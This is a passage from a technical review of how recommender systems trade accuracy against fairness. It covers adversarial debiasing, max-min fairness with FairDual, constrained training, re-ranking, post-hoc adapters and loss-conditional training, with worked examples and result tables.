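If a user's embedding contains no information about gender, scores computed from it can't depend on gender. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, train towards that condition with the same kind of gender-predicting adversary as Cofair. Training alternates between five steps that update the adversary to improve its predictions and one step that updates the recommender to lower its own loss plus λ times a term that is large when the adversary predicts well.

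Hiding the group can make recommendations less personal, as the four film-watchers show. Ida and Jon have the embedding (0.9, 0.1), and Kim and Lou have (0.1, 0.9), so the first number reveals the group. Hiding the group completely means giving all four the same embedding, say (0.5, 0.5). Everyone then gets *Brazil* first, with the other two films tied. Bose and Hamilton prove that the information about the group vanishes as λ grows without limit, if the networks are flexible enough, but they note that this can happen through a constant embedding.

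To test the result, they froze the embeddings and trained a new classifier to predict gender from them. On MovieLens-1M, the adversaries lowered the classifier's score from 0.712 to 0.511, where 0.5 is guessing, and raised the error in predicted ratings from 0.865 to 1.01, or 17%. On a knowledge base where the "sensitive" attributes were closely tied to the facts the model had to predict, the adversaries removed less information and hurt predictions more. The average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542.

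The model is partly adjustable. It has a separate filter for each attribute, and training switches the filters on and off at random, so a user can later ask it to ignore age but not gender. But the filtering strength is fixed, at λ = 1,000 by default, and changing it requires retraining.

### A penalty for the worst-off group

Max-min fairness aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, so its penalty is λ times the highest group loss. *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary training misestimates this penalty.

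Training works through the data in mini-batches, which are small random samples. An ordinary loss is a sum over records, so the batch losses add up to the full loss. A maximum does not add up in this way. Suppose two groups of articles have these losses:

| | News | Sport | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Batch 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Both together | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose the losses for news and sport are 4 and 2 in batch 1, and 1 and 5 in batch 2. The two batch maxima add up to 9, but the maximum of the full losses is 7. In batch 1, training also gives extra weight to news, although sport is worse off overall. In their proof, Xu and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth function, a power of each group's loss, which makes the batch total too low instead of too high. With squares, the full losses give 25 + 49 = 74 and the batches only 16 + 4 + 1 + 25 = 46.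 They call the difference between the true objective and the one that mini-batches minimise the Jensen gap. In their simulation, it widened with smaller batches and more groups.

Their method, FairDual, removes the maximum. They rewrite the problem so that each group's ordinary loss has its own weight, and a weighted sum does add up across batches. FairDual then has to find the weights while the recommender trains. For each batch it

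1. multiplies each record's loss by the weight of its group and updates the recommender;
2. estimates how much ranking score each group's items are collecting, by scoring the batch's users against a random sample of items;
3. deducts that amount from a budget that each group receives at the start of every pass through the data;
4. raises the weights of groups with a lot of budget left and lowers the others.

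λ limits how far the weights can move. The researchers prove a bound on the remaining gap, which still grows with smaller batches and more groups.

Xu and colleagues used a fine-tuned language model as the recommender on MIND, a set of clicks on Microsoft's news site. Compared with training without a fairness term, FairDual raised NDCG@5 from 1.02% to 1.15% and MMF@5, the ranking score of the worst-off fifth of the groups, from 1.63% to 2.82%. Accuracy rose as the fairness weight λ went from 0 to 5 and fell after that. They attribute the rise to a moderate λ correcting popularity bias, the tendency of a recommender trained on clicks to lean too far towards groups that already get many of them. Beyond that point, they argue, a larger λ widens the Jensen gap and accuracy suffers.

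They checked this explanation with SASRec, a smaller recommender, by adding a standard popularity correction that gives clicks on popular items less weight.

| λ | NDCG@5 (%) | MMF@5 (%) | NDCG@5 with correction (%) | MMF@5 with correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 4.50 | 0.59 | 10.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 11.98 | 0.56 | 12.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 13.46 | 0.56 | 12.40 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 13.76 | 0.58 | 14.36 |

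With the correction in place, a larger λ no longer raises accuracy, as expected under the popularity explanation. But the correction without FairDual scores 0.58%, well below FairDual's 0.67% at λ = 5, so popularity may be only part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues report that the correction interferes with FairDual's convergence, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. All these accuracies are also very low, and weak recommenders have the most room to improve on both measures.

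In the uncorrected columns, the model at λ = 5 dominates the other three. Four training runs therefore leave a "frontier" of one point.

### Why λ is hard to read

In the same table, MMF@5 rises unevenly with λ. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 added 7.5 points, while raising it from 2 to 5, an increase more than three times as large, added 0.3.

The effect of λ depends on the amount of data as well as the scale of the stand-in loss. If L_rec is a sum over records, as in the BPR formula, and L_fair is a difference between two averages, then doubling the data doubles L_rec but leaves L_fair about the same, so the same λ has half as much influence.

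The underlying recommender, often called the backbone, also affects the outcome. The FairDual experiments retested Yao and Huang's approach on MIND with three backbones. MMF@5 was 0.05% with BPR, 5.62% with the sequence model GRU4Rec and 10.52% with SASRec. Some of that spread must come from the backbones themselves, but an operator who reused a weight from one backbone on another could not expect a similar result.

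Operators who need a particular level of fairness must therefore search for it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) illustrate this in *Position* with a different requirement, that a neural network use only half its connections. They needed seven complete training runs to find a weight for this requirement that brought the network within one percentage point of the target.

### Training towards a stated limit

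Ramirez and colleagues argue that designers with a firm requirement should write it into the problem: minimise L_rec subject to L_fair ≤ ε, where ε is the most unfairness they will accept. A common method, the Lagrangian approach, keeps the weighted sum but adjusts λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (L_fair − ε))

η is a step size. λ rises while the fairness loss is above the limit ε and falls while it is below. With ε = 0.05 and η = 10, a fairness loss of 0.15 raises λ by 1, and a loss of 0.03 lowers it by 0.2. With η = 0, λ never changes, which is fixed-penalty training.

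They compared fixed weights with an adjusted weight on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With the adjusted weight, the average settled at 70% for 15 of 20 step sizes. Accuracy was also higher, at 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the 70% target. A finer grid might well have included a suitable fixed weight, as they acknowledge, but only in a narrow range.

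To trace a frontier this way, researchers would vary ε instead of λ. Because ε is in units of the fairness loss, a limit of 0.10 means the same thing with any backbone. The limit applies to the stand-in loss on the training data, so lists for new users may exceed it. Mini-batches give noisy estimates of L_fair, which can make λ fluctuate or oscillate. Ramirez and colleagues recommend ordinary penalties when fairness is a preference to weigh against accuracy and there is no clear threshold.

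For recommenders, the evidence in favour of limits is mixed. Huang, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Centric Multi-Objective Learning Framework for Responsible Recommendation Systems*, tried setting limits on their objectives and found no advantage over a plain weighted sum. They suspect this is specific to their method, which pursues every objective by changing how often it samples each record during training. They kept the weighted sum and added a controller that holds the accuracy loss near a preset value by raising the weight on accuracy when the loss drifts above it.

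### Following several gradients at once

Multiple-gradient methods don't need a preset λ. At each training step, they compute each loss's gradient, which shows how that loss changes with the model's parameters, and look for a parameter update that lowers all the losses at once.

Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, and the gradient of the accuracy loss is (2, 0) and the gradient of the fairness loss is (−1, 1). The method takes the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, which is (0.2, 0.6), with a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on fairness. A small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at the same rate. With equal weights, the average would be (0.5, 0.5), and a small step in the opposite direction would lower the accuracy loss but leave the fairness loss unchanged.

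Training stops when the shortest average of the gradients is zero, because no small step can then improve every loss. Such a model is called Pareto stationary. Every model that is undominated on the training losses is stationary, but a stationary model can still be dominated by a very different one. Wu and colleagues apply the method to an accuracy loss and four fairness losses, for gender, age, popularity and genre. They guarantee that the resulting model is stationary, but guarantee that it is optimal only under further assumptions. Each run produces one model, and the operator has little control over where on the frontier it lies. Wu and colleagues choose among their candidates with a "least misery" rule, which judges each by its worst result.

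*Fairly Recommending with Social Attributes* (Jin, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) presents SoFA, a version with more control. It balances two kinds of item-side fairness. The first measures the gap in exposure between groups of items. The second also counts the followers of the users who see the items, since those users may pass them on. SoFA divides the possible ratios between the two gaps into five regions and trains one model for each.

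It also sets an accuracy guarantee. The designer chooses a ceiling for the BPR loss, by default the loss of a plain recommender. While the loss is above the ceiling, the accuracy gradient joins the ones that each step must reduce. Below it, accuracy has no influence on the direction. These are some of the results on KuaiRec, a set of short-video records:

| Model | NDCG@5 | Exposure gap | Follower-weighted gap |
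|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.2426 | 0.0966 | 0.1119 |
| Fixed penalty on exposure gap | 0.2389 | 0.0062 | 0.0168 |
| SoFA, region 0 | 0.2349 | 0.0296 | 0.0096 |
| SoFA, region 3 | 0.2413 | 0.0074 | 0.0194 |
| SoFA, region 4 | 0.2402 | 0.0046 | 0.0227 |

Both approaches removed most of the unfairness with a small loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues conclude that SoFA beats the alternatives in every case, but none of these three SoFA models dominates the fixed penalty or is dominated by it. The ceiling did help, since NDCG@5 in region 3 fell to 0.2212 without it.

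The guarantee covers the training loss, but test accuracy can still fall sharply. On Epinions, a set of product ratings, NDCG@5 in region 4 was 0.0185, against 0.0443 for the plain recommender. The ceiling also doesn't work as a trade-off parameter. When Jin and colleagues raised it by 10% or 20% on KuaiRec, accuracy fell and fairness got worse in most regions.

### What separate models do well

Each separate model uses all its capacity for one setting. A model trained at λ = 0 can use all the information about a user's group in its embeddings, and one trained at a high λ can learn quite different embeddings that hide the group. A single adjustable model has to produce both kinds of behaviour from one set of weights, or from weights derived from a shared source. Separate training also works with any backbone and any of the fairness losses above, and designers can tune the learning rate and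 other choices for each setting.

For these reasons, researchers use separate models as the reference for adjustable ones, as Jia and colleagues did when they compared hypervolumes for RecSoup. Every extra point takes a full training run, so researchers may train only a few models, and some of those may be dominated, like three of the four in the FairDual table. An adjustable model evaluated at eleven settings can then cover more area simply because it has more points. A fair comparison needs the same number of settings on both sides, and separate models tuned as carefully as the adjustable one.

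## What can re-ranking do with the same parameter?

Re-ranking avoids the extra training runs that separate models need, because it does not change the trained model. A re-ranker takes the model's scores for a user's candidate items, combines them with a fairness term of weight λ, and builds a new list. When the operator changes λ, only the re-ranking has to run again.

### A greedy re-ranker at two settings

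The simplest kind, slot-wise re-ranking in the terms of *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023), fills the list one place at a time. For each place, it gives every remaining candidate the score

(1 − λ) · relevance + λ · fairness gain

and takes the highest. Relevance is the model's own prediction. Designers can define the fairness gain in many ways. Here it is the share of the list that the item's group should have, minus the share it has so far.

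Suppose a user has five candidates for a list of three. P1, P2 and P3 are popular items with relevances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and L1 and L2 are long-tail items with relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. Each group should get half the list. P1 takes first place whatever the weight λ, because both groups start with a gain of 0.5. The popular group then holds the whole list, so its gain for second place falls to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, while the long-tail group's stays at 0.5. At λ = 0.1, P2 takes second place with a score of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.67, against 0.59 for L1. At λ = 0.3, L1 takes it with 0.57, against 0.41 for P2.

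| Place | Best popular item at λ = 0.1 | Best long-tail item at λ = 0.1 | Best popular item at λ = 0.3 | Best long-tail item at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1, 0.86 | L1, 0.59 | P1, 0.78 | L1, 0.57 |
| 2 | P2, 0.67 | L1, 0.59 | P2, 0.41 | L1, 0.57 |
| 3 | P3, 0.58 | L1, 0.59 | P2, 0.56 | L2, 0.28 |

This user's list is P1, P2, L1 at λ = 0.1 and P1, L1, P2 at λ = 0.3. The only other version is the original, P1, P2, P3, which appears when λ is below 0.09. The list stops changing above λ = 0.17. Other users' lists change at other values of λ, so the average over many users changes more smoothly.

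A greedy re-ranker picks each item without considering later picks, so an early choice can rule out a balanced list. In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) compared greedy lists with the best of all possible orders on synthetic queries of eight items. The greedy lists were close to the best when accuracy had more than half the weight, but fell behind when fairness had more. Beam search, which extends several partial lists at once, came closer to the best order. Keeping four partial lists was enough for the best results.

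### Why a re-ranker can beat a trained score

A model trained with a fairness penalty still ranks items by score. Singh and colleagues prove that no way of scoring items one at a time can reach every trade-off between accuracy and exposure fairness. To see why, suppose a list has three equally relevant items, one from group a and two from group b, and its three places have exposures of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. Unfairness is the difference between the groups' average exposure.

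| Order | Unfairness |
|---|---|
| a, b, b | 0.43 |
| b, b, a | 0.32 |
| b, a, b | 0.12 |

The two b items are alike, so they get the same score, and sorting can never put the a item between them. Sorting must also put the same group first on every list. If a goes first, sorting gives the worst order here, and if b goes first, it gives the worst order for lists with one b and two a's. Adding random noise to the scores does not close the gap. A re-ranker avoids the problem because it takes the rest of the list into account.

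The proof covers fairness of exposure but not fairness defined on the scores themselves, such as hiding a user's gender. It also assumes that the candidates vary from query to query, as with job applicants. A recommender that ranks one fixed catalogue has more freedom because it can learn separate scores for each user.

The gap can also be small. When Singh and colleagues added up exposure over all queries, with equal weights on the two aims, the best scoring rule reached a utility of 13.27 and an unfairness of 0.33. Direct optimisation reached 13.21 and 0. (At accuracy weights of 0.8 and 0.9, their "optimal" solution came out slightly worse than the best scoring rule, which a true optimum cannot do.)

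### Two earlier optimisation methods

Before this work, researchers had already replaced the greedy rule with exact optimisation. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, start from six job applicants, three men with relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting puts all the men first. With the usual discount of 1/log₂(1 + rank), the men get an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, or 45% less, for a difference in relevance of 0.03. (The paper gives 30%, which fits the absolute difference of 0.32 better than the ratio.)

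Their method looks for probabilities instead of a single ranking. P_ij is the probability that applicant i gets rank j, u_i is the applicant's relevance and v_j the exposure at that rank:

maximise Σ u_i · P_ij · v_j

subject to every row and column of P adding up to 1, and to a fairness condition such as equal average exposure for men and women. Everything here is linear in P, so a standard linear-programming solver finds the optimum. Six applicants have 720 possible rankings, but P has only 36 entries. A known decomposition then turns P into a lottery over actual rankings.

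For the six applicants, the solution chooses with equal probability between two lists that alternate men and women, one with the best man on top and one with the best woman on top. Average exposure is then equal, and expected utility falls by only 0.4%. An operator who can accept some inequality can limit it instead of requiring equality, and use that limit as the adjustable parameter. Exposure is equal only on average, though, and the list with a man on top still gives men a total exposure of 1.89 and women 1.42. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) extends the programme to top-K lists, for which P needs only K columns.

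Li and colleagues used integer programming to narrow the gap in F1 (an accuracy measure based on hits) between the most active 5% of shoppers and everyone else. A variable W_ij is 1 if item j goes on user i's list and 0 if not. The programme maximises the total of the model's scores for the chosen items, subject to K items per user and an F1 gap of at most ε. The gap depends on all the lists, so the solver has to choose them together. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) recommends this global approach for user fairness over re-ranking one list at a time. Solving the programme exactly is infeasible at this scale, so Li and colleagues relied on a commercial solver's fast heuristics.

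On Amazon's grocery data, with a recommender called NeuMF, NDCG@10 for active shoppers fell from 68.3% to 50.0%. For the others it rose from 36.1% to 39.2%, and since they are the great majority, the overall figure rose from 38.9% to 40.1%. (Scores are this high because each test ranked a user's hidden items against only 100 random ones.)

Without the limit on F1, the programme would just return the model's own top ten, so the gain for the less active shoppers must come from that limit. Checking the limit requires labels for which items each user likes. A live system has no labels for future purchases and would have to estimate them, so it might gain less.

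### Taxes and running totals

Newer re-rankers count exposure as users arrive. ElasticRank, from the elasticity study by Xu and colleagues, builds on their comparison of fairness with a tax, which *A Taxation Perspective for Fair Re-ranking* (2024) had already applied to re-ranking. It keeps a running total v_g of the predicted scores that each group's items have collected. For each user, it

1. picks an anchor group, which ranks somewhere between the middle and the top by running total;
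2. adds to each item's score the bonus (1 − t) · v_g^(−t) · (v_a^(1−t) − v_g^(1−t)), where v_a is the anchor's total;
3. recommends the K items with the highest sums and updates the totals.

The trade-off parameter is t, which Xu and colleagues tune between 1 and 2. At t = 1, the bonus is 0 for every group. If a group's total is 1 and the anchor's is 4, the group's bonus is 0.25 at t = 1.5 and 0.75 at t = 2. Groups at the anchor's level get no bonus, and groups above it get a small deduction. The bonus shrinks as the totals grow. At t = 2, it falls from 0.75 to 0.00075 when the totals are 10 and 40 instead of 1 and 4. A service that runs for months would therefore have to reset or rescale its totals.

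On a set of games from the Steam store, ElasticRank kept 99.5% of NDCG@10 and was fairer than seven other re-rankers. This NDCG uses the model's predicted scores as the measure of relevance, so the result shows that the new lists kept nearly all the predicted relevance, but not how many hidden items they found.

### An adapter fitted after training

Li and Hong (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, put a small trained network where a re-ranker would have a rule. The recommender stays frozen. An adapter with about 2,100 parameters reads the user's and the item's embeddings and outputs a correction, which the system adds to the original score before sorting. They train it with a loss called HEFA (hierarchical exposure fairness alignment) and an accuracy term:

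L = λ_inter · (divergence between groups) + λ_intra · (divergence within groups) + λ_acc · (1 − NDCG)

Both divergences compare providers' exposure with a target. A differentiable approximation of sorting makes the NDCG and exposure terms trainable.

The KL divergence from the exposure targets divides exactly into a between-group part and a within-group part when each group's target is the sum of its providers' targets. Suppose providers A and B form one group, with 50% and 30% of exposure, and C and D form another, with 10% each, while the target is 25% for every provider. The 80:20 imbalance between the groups accounts for 88% of the total KL divergence, and A's lead over B accounts for the other 12%. A platform can weight the two parts differently.

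Li and Hong tested this on Amazon Beauty, with brands as providers. They sorted the brands by past exposure into a head (the top 20%), a middle (the next 60%) and a tail (the bottom 20%). With λ_acc fixed at 10⁻⁴, raising λ_inter to five times λ_intra moved exposure from the head to the other two groups. Raising λ_intra to five times λ_inter made exposure more equal within all three groups. The controls are not fully independent, because setting λ_inter to 0 made exposure less equal within the middle and the tail.

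λ_acc is a weight on accuracy, so it runs in the opposite direction to λ. On the same data it had three regimes:

| λ_acc | Effect on Amazon Beauty |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁴ | Lowest Gini index, with a moderate loss of accuracy |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Accuracy improves and fairness gradually worsens |
| 10⁻² and above | Both level off, and the adapter changes almost nothing |

Each of the six values tested is ten times the last, so the thresholds are only accurate to about a factor of ten. Nearly all the useful adjustment happens between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, or a λ between 1,000 and 10,000 in the notation of the earlier sections.

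A new setting requires refitting the adapter, because the three weights appear only in its training loss and the finished adapter doesn't take them as input. Refitting takes much less computation than retraining the recommender, since the best version of the default adapter came after 27 passes through the data. But an operator can't change λ_acc while the system is running, as they can with the greedy rule.

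### What re-ranking makes easier

A re-ranker needs only scores, so it works with any backbone. Li and colleagues applied the same integer programme to four recommenders, including one that models the order of a user's actions. The operator can also upgrade the model without changing the fairness step. On MovieLens-100K, Singh and colleagues' re-rankers did about as well as a scorer trained for each trade-off when they used a linear model of relevance, and outperformed that scorer at every weight when they used a slightly better model.

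Re-ranking is also easier to audit. An operator who stores the list before and after the fairness step can see which items λ moved and how much predicted relevance each move lost. A penalty in training changes all the embeddings, so the operator would need to train a second model to get a "before" list for comparison.

### What limits it

A re-ranker can only choose from the candidates it receives. If the model in the five-item example sent only its top three items to the re-ranker, all of them would be popular and no λ could bring in L1. In *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) re-ranked lists of 20, 50 and 100 candidates down to ten. Longer lists gave fairer but less accurate results, and on MovieLens one re-ranker took about 3.7 times as long with 100 candidates as with 20.

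Retraining the model on better input improved the re-ranked results more than giving the re-ranker a longer list of candidates. Mansoury and colleagues retrained the model on percentiles, which show where a rating falls among all the ratings of the same item, to stop popular items from benefiting twice from their many high ratings. With 20 candidates from this model, a re-ranker called FairMatch put 33.5% of the catalogue on at least one recommendation list, with an NDCG of 0.11. With 100 candidates from the model trained on raw ratings, it reached 25.3% and an NDCG of 0.068, so re-ranking could not fully make up for what the original model had learned.

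Re-ranking is also constrained by its need for group labels. These are usually on file for items, since a shop knows its brands, but they may be sensitive for users. To make the two swaps that equalised the film-watchers' lists, a re-ranker would have to know which group Jon and Lou belong to when it serves them. An adversary needs such labels only during training, and the HEFA adapter needs provider labels only while it is being fitted.

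Finally, the operator has to decide whether to count exposure within each list or across users. Suppose half the users want only popular items and the other half want only long-tail ones. Their lists are already fair taken together, but a rule that balances each list separately would change every list and lower accuracy without improving total exposure. Counting across users avoids this, but then each user's list depends on which users were served earlier, and a system running on many servers has to keep its exposure totals synchronized.

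### Re-ranking and training on the same data

Li and Hong used the same data to compare re-rankers with methods that act during training. The table gives NDCG@20 and the Gini index of providers' exposure (lower is fairer) on Amazon Beauty for three backbones.

| Method | Where it acts | BPR | LightGCN | SGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness step | – | 0.1000 / 0.726 | 0.1254 / 0.710 | 0.1639 / 0.697 |
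| Multi-FR | Training | 0.0912 / 0.664 | 0.1022 / 0.675 | 0.1265 / 0.670 |
| SDRO | Training | 0.0935 / 0.631 | 0.1012 / 0.662 | 0.1225 / 0.663 |
| FairDual | Training | 0.0934 / 0.646 | 0.1150 / 0.688 | 0.1439 / 0.658 |
| CPFair | Re-ranking | 0.0932 / 0.643 | 0.1111 / 0.653 | 0.1344 / 0.656 |
| ElasticRank | Re-ranking | 0.0885 / 0.642 | 0.1020 / 0.687 | 0.1329 / 0.652 |
| HEFA adapter | After training | 0.0943 / 0.628 | 0.1204 / 0.643 | 0.1507 / 0.639 |

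Multi-FR, the multiple-gradient method of Wu and colleagues, is the closest of these to a fairness penalty in training. The re-ranker CPFair dominates Multi-FR with every backbone. CPFair also dominates SDRO, which trains for the worst-served users, with LightGCN and SGL, but SDRO dominates CPFair with BPR. Neither CPFair nor FairDual ever dominates the other. On this evidence, re-ranking is competitive with training for fairness, and which is better depends on the backbone.

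The adapter dominates every other fairness method in the table, but its lead depends on the measure. By the coefficient of variation, the spread of exposure relative to its average, the adapter on BPR scored 2.25, worse than the 2.07 of the model with no fairness step and far behind CPFair's 1.56. Li and Hong also report each method at only one setting, chosen by its Gini index on validation data. Comparing whole curves takes several settings per method. A later section covers a benchmark that does this, comparing a re-ranker called MMR with retrained and adjustable models.

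The two studies of ElasticRank also report different results for its speed. Xu and colleagues found it ten to a hundred times faster than its two strongest rivals, and it took as little computation as ordinary sorting. In Li and Hong's tests, ElasticRank and CPFair became much slower on larger datasets, while the adapter took little longer than the original model.

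## How can one network be trained for every setting at once?

Separate models need a full training run for every setting, and a re-ranker can only rearrange the candidates it receives. Loss-conditional training avoids both limits by making the trade-off parameter λ an input to the network, which is then called a conditioned model. *You Only Train Once* (Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, 2020) introduced the method and tested it on image generation, image compression and style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. In compression, for example, developers usually train a separate model for each balance between file size and image quality, although these models solve nearly the same problem and could share much of what they learn (Dosovitskiy, 2020, *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training*).

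### A new λ at every step

Applied to a recommender, each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a value of λ from a chosen distribution P.
2. Feed λ to the network along with a batch of training records.
3. Compute L_rec + λ · L_fair, using the same λ as the weight.
4. Adjust the network slightly to lower that total.

Over the whole run, training minimises the average

E_{λ∼P} [ L_rec(θ, λ) + λ · L_fair(θ, λ) ]

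Here θ is the network's weights, and E_{λ∼P} is the average over values of λ drawn from P. Both losses depend on λ because the network's output does. Fixed-penalty training is the special case where P always gives the same λ. After training, the operator can feed in any λ from the range P covers.

The method needs λ both as an input to the network and as a weight in the loss. If λ weighted the loss but did not enter the network, the output would be the same at every setting, and the average loss would reduce to L_rec + (mean of λ) · L_fair, which is ordinary fixed-penalty training at the mean of P. If λ entered the network but did not weight the loss, training would not push the network to change its output with λ.

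Dosovitskiy describes drawing new loss weights for each training example. Taufiq and colleagues, who adapted the method to fairness, instead draw one λ per batch. This suits group fairness because L_fair compares the average results of two groups within a batch, and the comparison is hard to interpret if λ differs between people in the batch.

### Layers that scale and shift

The usual way to feed λ to the network is feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. At a chosen layer, it replaces each internal feature f_k with

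f′_k = γ_k(λ) · f_k + β_k(λ)

Small extra networks take λ and output the scale γ_k and the shift β_k. The rest of the network keeps the same weights at every setting.

For the four film-watchers, suppose a layer stores each user's embedding as the sum and difference of its two numbers. Ida and Jon have a sum of 1 and a difference of 0.8, while Kim and Lou have 1 and −0.8, so only the difference differs between the groups. A FiLM layer could multiply the difference by 1 at λ = 0, by 0.5 at a moderate λ and by 0 at a very high one. Ida's embedding would then change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3) and then to (0.5, 0.5).

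Her list would not change as smoothly, because lists can jump even when the control inside the network is smooth. At (0.7, 0.3), her scores are 0.7 for *Alien*, 0.6 for *Brazil* and 0.3 for *Casablanca*, so she gets the same two films as before. DP@2 stays at 0.5 until the multiplier reaches 0, where *Alien* and *Casablanca* tie.

*FiLM* (2017) introduced these layers for answering questions about images. Its experiments suggest that being able to switch features off helps accuracy. Accuracy fell when the researchers restricted the scale to positive values, which prevented the network from zeroing out or reversing a feature. Moving the layers within each block made little difference.

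Conditioning only the end of a network can work much worse than conditioning every layer. *Rate as a Feature, Not a Nuisance* (2026) uses FiLM to condition a network on how densely an event-based sensor has recorded a scene, which is a property of the data rather than a loss weight. FiLM in every layer raised the score by 3.5 percentage points over the baseline, while FiLM on the final pooled features alone lowered it by 0.6. A baseline with a matching number of extra parameters but no conditioning gained 1.1 points, so added capacity explains only about a third of the benefit.

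### Why one network could match them all

Proposition 1 of Dosovitskiy and Djolonga states that a conditioned model with enough capacity performs as well as separately trained models. The reasoning behind it is short:

1. For each λ, let m(λ) be the lowest total loss that any separate model could reach.
2. A conditioned model can't go below m(λ) at any λ, so its average loss can't go below the average of m(λ).
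3. If the network is flexible enough to reproduce the best separate model at every λ, it can reach that average exactly.
4. A network that reaches it must match m(λ) at practically every λ that P can draw. A shortfall at one setting would raise the average, and no other setting could make up for it by going below its own minimum.

The result holds for any P that covers the settings the operator wants, but it guarantees nothing for values of λ outside P's range. It also assumes that training finds the true minimum. Because it applies only to the training loss, it does not guarantee any level of DP@K or NDCG@K for new users.

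### What a limited network does instead

A real network has limited capacity, so fitting some settings better can mean fitting others worse, and the choice of P determines which ones it fits well. For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number θ, with an accuracy loss of θ² and a fairness loss of (1 − θ)². The best θ for a given λ is λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.09 at λ = 0.1, 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.91 at λ = 10. In the worst case, the network can't respond to λ at all and must use one θ for every setting. As shown above, training then gives it the best θ for the mean of P.

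| How training draws λ | Mean λ | θ the network settles on |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 10 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.000001 to 10 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Taufiq and colleagues use the logarithmic version, following the original method. It draws λ equally often from each of seven factors of ten, so 57% of the draws are below 0.01, where the fairness term has little effect. Drawing λ evenly between 0 and 10 puts 90% of the draws above 1. Networks that respond partly to λ fall between the two extremes, so the same network would be strong at different ends of the frontier depending on which distribution it was trained with.

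The scale of the loss also affects how much each setting influences training. In the toy model, missing the best θ by a given amount adds (1 + λ) times the squared miss to the total loss. The same miss therefore counts about 11 times as much at λ = 10 as at λ near 0, so fairness-heavy settings affect the network more each time they are drawn. Weights that add up to 1, as in (1 − w) · L_rec + w · L_fair, remove this effect in the toy model but not in general, because the two losses can have very different scales.

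The number of adjustable weights also matters. In *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data*, Lieberman, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used loss-conditional training on classifiers for rare classes, with a three-parameter loss. They tried conditioning on each parameter alone and on all three. Conditioning on the parameter that sets a safety margin for the rare class was especially good at raising average performance and reducing its variation.

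Their experiments also show that separate models are an unreliable baseline. They trained 512 networks that differed only in the three parameters and measured their AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.74, and a curve fitted to all three parameters explained only 11% of the variance. Much of the rest came from other sources, such as randomness in training. At high imbalance, the conditioned model beat even the best fixed choice of parameters. This does not contradict Proposition 1, because real training runs do not reach the minimum m(λ).

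FiLM has drawbacks too. *FLOAT*, a method for balancing a classifier's accuracy against its resistance to tampered images, argues that FiLM adds parameters, is sensitive to tuning, and takes more training time and memory. FLOAT instead conditions the network's weights directly, as hypernetworks do.

### Fairness in classifiers

Taufiq and colleagues replaced the generic loss terms with a prediction loss and a fairness loss. For demographic parity, the fairness loss is the absolute difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities. They also trained versions for equal opportunity, which compares the groups' true-positive rates, and for equalised odds, which also compares their false-positive rates.

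They tested the method on two tables of personal records (Adult, for predicting income, and COMPAS, for predicting reoffending), the CelebA photographs, and Jigsaw, a set of online comments classified as toxic or not. One conditioned model took about 105 minutes to train, on average across the experiments. The separate models took about 100 minutes each, and each experiment used 40 of them.

They compared the two approaches by counting the separate models that fell outside the confidence intervals around the conditioned model's curve. Each cell gives the share of separate models that were worse than the interval, then the share that were better.

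| Dataset | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 10% |
| Adult | 2% / 3% | 3% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| CelebA | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Jigsaw | 12% / 0% | 53% / 0% | 13% / 0% |

Most separate models fell inside, so the conditioned model was usually about as good, within the width of the intervals. On Jigsaw it was often better. Taufiq and colleagues note that the separate models' results there varied a great deal at high accuracy, while the conditioned model traced a smooth curve. (Their overall summary puts 2% of separate models on the worse side, but these twelve figures average 7%.)

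These intervals already include the downward correction that Taufiq and colleagues made for two of the twelve curves, both on Adult. Before that correction, using a different type of interval, separate models on Adult beat the interval 54% of the time for equalised odds and 25% of the time for demographic parity. The conditioned model was clearly behind on those two curves. (A similar table for COMPAS has 80% of separate models beating the interval, but the accompanying text describes the conditioned model as better. Two columns may have been swapped.)

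The design of the Adult model may explain its weakness. For both Adult and COMPAS, the main model is a logistic regression, which gives each person a single score s(x), and FiLM acts only on that score:

h(x, λ) = γ(λ) · s(x) + β(λ)

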